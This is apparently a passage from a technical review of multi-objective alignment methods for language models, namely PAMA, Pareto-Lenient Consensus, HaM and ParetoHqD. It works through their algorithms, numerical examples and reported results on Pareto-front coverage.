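*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) introduces PAMA, a method that avoids computing separate gradients. PAMA calculates an advantage for each objective, sets negative advantages to zero, and takes the weighted average closest to zero, which is always the smallest value because none are negative. A response with advantages of 2 and 0.5 gets 0.5, and one with 2 and −1 gets 0. With ten objectives and ten billion parameters, this replaces about a trillion operations with ten, so a run takes about as much compute as ordinary PPO.

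He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto-stationary point, but their derivation leaves out the average over responses. Suppose three equally likely responses have advantages of (2, −0.1), (−0.1, 2) and (−1.9, −1.9). Generating the first two more often would raise both rewards. If the program applies the rule to each response separately, all three get zero and the policy does not change.

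In tests, PAMA had to produce long responses that were also positive (with GPT-2), humorous (GPT-2 XL) or harmless (LLaMA-2 7B). It did better overall than a fixed weighted sum and an approximate minimum-norm method. The main results are training curves for one setting at a time, without a trade-off front or a measure of how evenly points are spaced along it. Lu and colleagues reimplemented PAMA for mathematics from the published description because the code was not public. With GRPO, it reached only 36% accuracy, and its responses averaged 1,936 tokens, close to the limit of 2,048.

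### Pareto-Lenient Consensus

Tan and colleagues object that methods like these can get stuck where a temporary loss on one reward would open the way to larger gains on the others. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus, reduces the penalty for such losses:

1. Calculate an advantage for each objective at every token.
2. For each objective with a negative advantage, calculate the surplus S, a weighted sum of the other objectives' advantages. With two objectives, S is simply the other advantage.
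3. If S is positive, multiply the negative advantage by 2 / (1 + e^(S/τ)), where τ controls how sharply the penalty falls. Otherwise leave it unchanged.
4. Add the advantages with the user's weights and update the policy with PPO.

Suppose the weights are equal, τ = 0.5, and a response has advantages of 1 and −0.8. An ordinary weighted sum gives 0.10. The method multiplies −0.8 by 0.24, which raises the total to 0.40.

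The user's weights stay fixed during a run, but they can lead to a different policy. For the earlier prompt with two possible responses and β = 0.1, exact advantages and τ = 0.5 give these probabilities of the first response once training settles:

| Weight w | Ordinary weighted sum | With leniency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25% | 15% |
| 0.4 | 12% | 38% |
| 0.6 | 88% | 62% |
| 0.8 | 99.75% | 85% |

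With ordinary training at w = 0 and w = 1, leniency cuts the gap ratio from 314 to about 1.7. A response that the policy rarely writes has a large advantage on the reward it scores well on. The method then removes most of that response's penalty on the other reward, so the policy keeps producing both responses.

Tan and colleagues argue that the method becomes ordinary weighted training near the end, as the advantages shrink. In this example, however, the separate advantages remain large even at the optimum of ordinary weighted training, where each response's weighted advantages sum to zero.

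Leniency can also favour extreme responses over a good compromise. A response with advantages of 0.3 on both rewards has a weighted total of 0.30, with or without leniency. The lopsided response ranks below it under an ordinary weighted sum, with a total of 0.10, but above it with leniency, with a total of 0.40.

The experiments used Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, the HH-RLHF and BeaverTails data, and six weights between 0.1 and 0.9. The baselines were single-reward training, Rewarded Soups, GAPO and Rewards-in-Context. At equal weights on HH-RLHF, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored the lenient model 5.71 out of 10 for helpfulness and 9.28 for harmlessness, and GAPO 5.18 and 8.87.

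On BeaverTails, the lenient models had a maximum spread of 1.4, compared with 0.6 for Rewards-in-Context, and their hypervolume was about 32% higher. With three rewards on HH-RLHF, their hypervolume was about 19.2, compared with 14.2 for GAPO. They also did best on IGD, but those scores appear only in bar charts.

Tan and colleagues call the solutions "exceptionally well-distributed", but neither maximum spread nor IGD measures the gaps between them. They also left weighted-sum training at each weight out of the front comparison, so it is unclear how much leniency changed the coverage. They did remove leniency in two other tests, one comparing training curves and one adding noise to the rewards. Rewards were lower without it in both, but neither compared fronts.

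The choice of τ needs more testing. The listed setting is 0.5, but in a separate test on humour and helpfulness, that value had a combined score of 1.66, the lowest of the five values tested, compared with 2.68 at τ = 0.01.

### Training several policies for joint coverage

HaM, a 2024 method from Mukherjee and colleagues, trains several policies at once to maximise coverage, measured by their joint hypervolume. Two policies that do the same thing cover the same area, so the objective favours policies that differ.

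On a straight front from (1, 0) to (0, 1), with the reference point at (0, 0), the best five policies would divide the front into six equal parts, leaving 17% of it uncovered at each end. On the quarter circle, the best five would be almost evenly spaced, with a gap ratio of 1.09, but would leave about 20% uncovered at each end. A lower reference point would move the outer policies towards the ends.

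Training may not find this arrangement. A dominated policy adds no hypervolume, so a small change to it brings no gain, and the policy can get stuck.

HaM also calculates hypervolume from scores on a fixed dataset of responses, rather than from the average rewards of the policies' own responses. To score a policy on a reward, it multiplies each response's reward by the policy's log probability of producing that response, averages the products, and rescales the average to between 0 and 1. Policies that are evenly spaced on these scores may not be evenly spaced on average rewards.

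The five policies share one network to save memory and differ only in the final layer, which turns the network's output into token probabilities. Mukherjee and colleagues trained OPT models with 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters for harmlessness, helpfulness, humour, faithfulness and avoiding hallucination. They compared HaM with Rewards-in-Context and with five models fine-tuned on weighted sums of the same kind of scores.

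In nine comparisons with two rewards, HaM's front dominated the Rewards-in-Context front six times and the weighted sums' front six times. HaM's front improved when it used eight policies instead of four. The results are given as plots and counts of dominance, with no measure of how the points are spaced along the front.

Mukherjee and colleagues grouped 200 prompts into clusters and plotted each policy's rewards on each cluster, so some of the spread in the plots comes from differences between prompts. The plots do not show how the five policies' overall averages are spaced either.

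### Fine-tuning on data near the front

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ParetoHqD*, replace the weighted sum with a direction in the space of rewards. If both rewards run from 0 to 1, the direction for weights of 0.3 and 0.7 starts at the ideal point (1, 1) and passes through (0.3, 0.7). The method then trains one model for each direction:

1. Score every response in a dataset with the reward models.
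2. Keep the responses that no other response dominates. If there are too few, remove them, find the next layer of undominated responses, and add it.
3. Fine-tune a model on the 100 kept responses closest to the chosen direction.
4. Use three of the resulting models, two near the extremes and one near equal weights, to write responses to 10,000 prompts.
5. Filter the new responses in the same way, and fine-tune each model further on the 50 closest to its direction.

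Unlike a weighted sum, a direction can select data in a dent of the front. Gu and colleagues confirmed this on a dataset they built with such a dent. With two rewards, the directions lead to the same points as Tchebycheff scalarisation at the same weights, so they also space points evenly on a straight front but not on the quarter circle.

These are positions among individual responses in a dataset, not average rewards of trained models. The filter also compares responses to different prompts, so it can favour prompts where high scores are easy to get.

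Gu and colleagues tested the method with Llama 2 7B on the assistant task and on Reddit summaries. The table gives their results for harmlessness and helpfulness. They counted a response as collapsed if it repeated a phrase more than three times or had fewer than five words.

| Method | Hypervolume | GPU hours | Collapsed responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted-sum training | 0.38 | 2,273 | 35% |
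| Rewarded Soups | 0.36 | 924 | 31% |
| Multi-objective decoding | 0.35 | 924 | 50% |
| MODPO | 0.51 | 514 | 14% |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.63 | 132 | 42% |
| ParetoHqD | 0.75 | 56 | 7% |

Weighted-sum training and MODPO covered five weights and the other methods covered 11, which gives the other methods a small advantage in hypervolume. ParetoHqD's front is clearly better than the rest in the plots, but Gu and colleagues did not measure how evenly its models are spaced.

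They also report, again based on a plot, that Rewards-in-Context produced a poorly distributed front on the summaries and missed many trade-offs. They blame the rule that converts weights to target scores. With two rewards, any reward with a weight of at least 0.5 gets its highest score in the data as its target, and only the other target varies. At equal weights, both targets are the highest scores. At 0.7 and 0.3, the first target is the highest score and the second is 60% of the way up that reward's range. These targets follow the edges of the rectangle of possible scores instead of the front, and the model may be unable to reach most of them.

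The conversion rule is a plausible cause, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Rewards-in-Context used the same rule on the assistant task and had the second-best front there. Gu and colleagues did not test Rewards-in-Context with a different rule. Another possible cause is that the summary rewards hardly conflict, which would leave few trade-offs to find. Lee and colleagues found this with two similar summary rewards.
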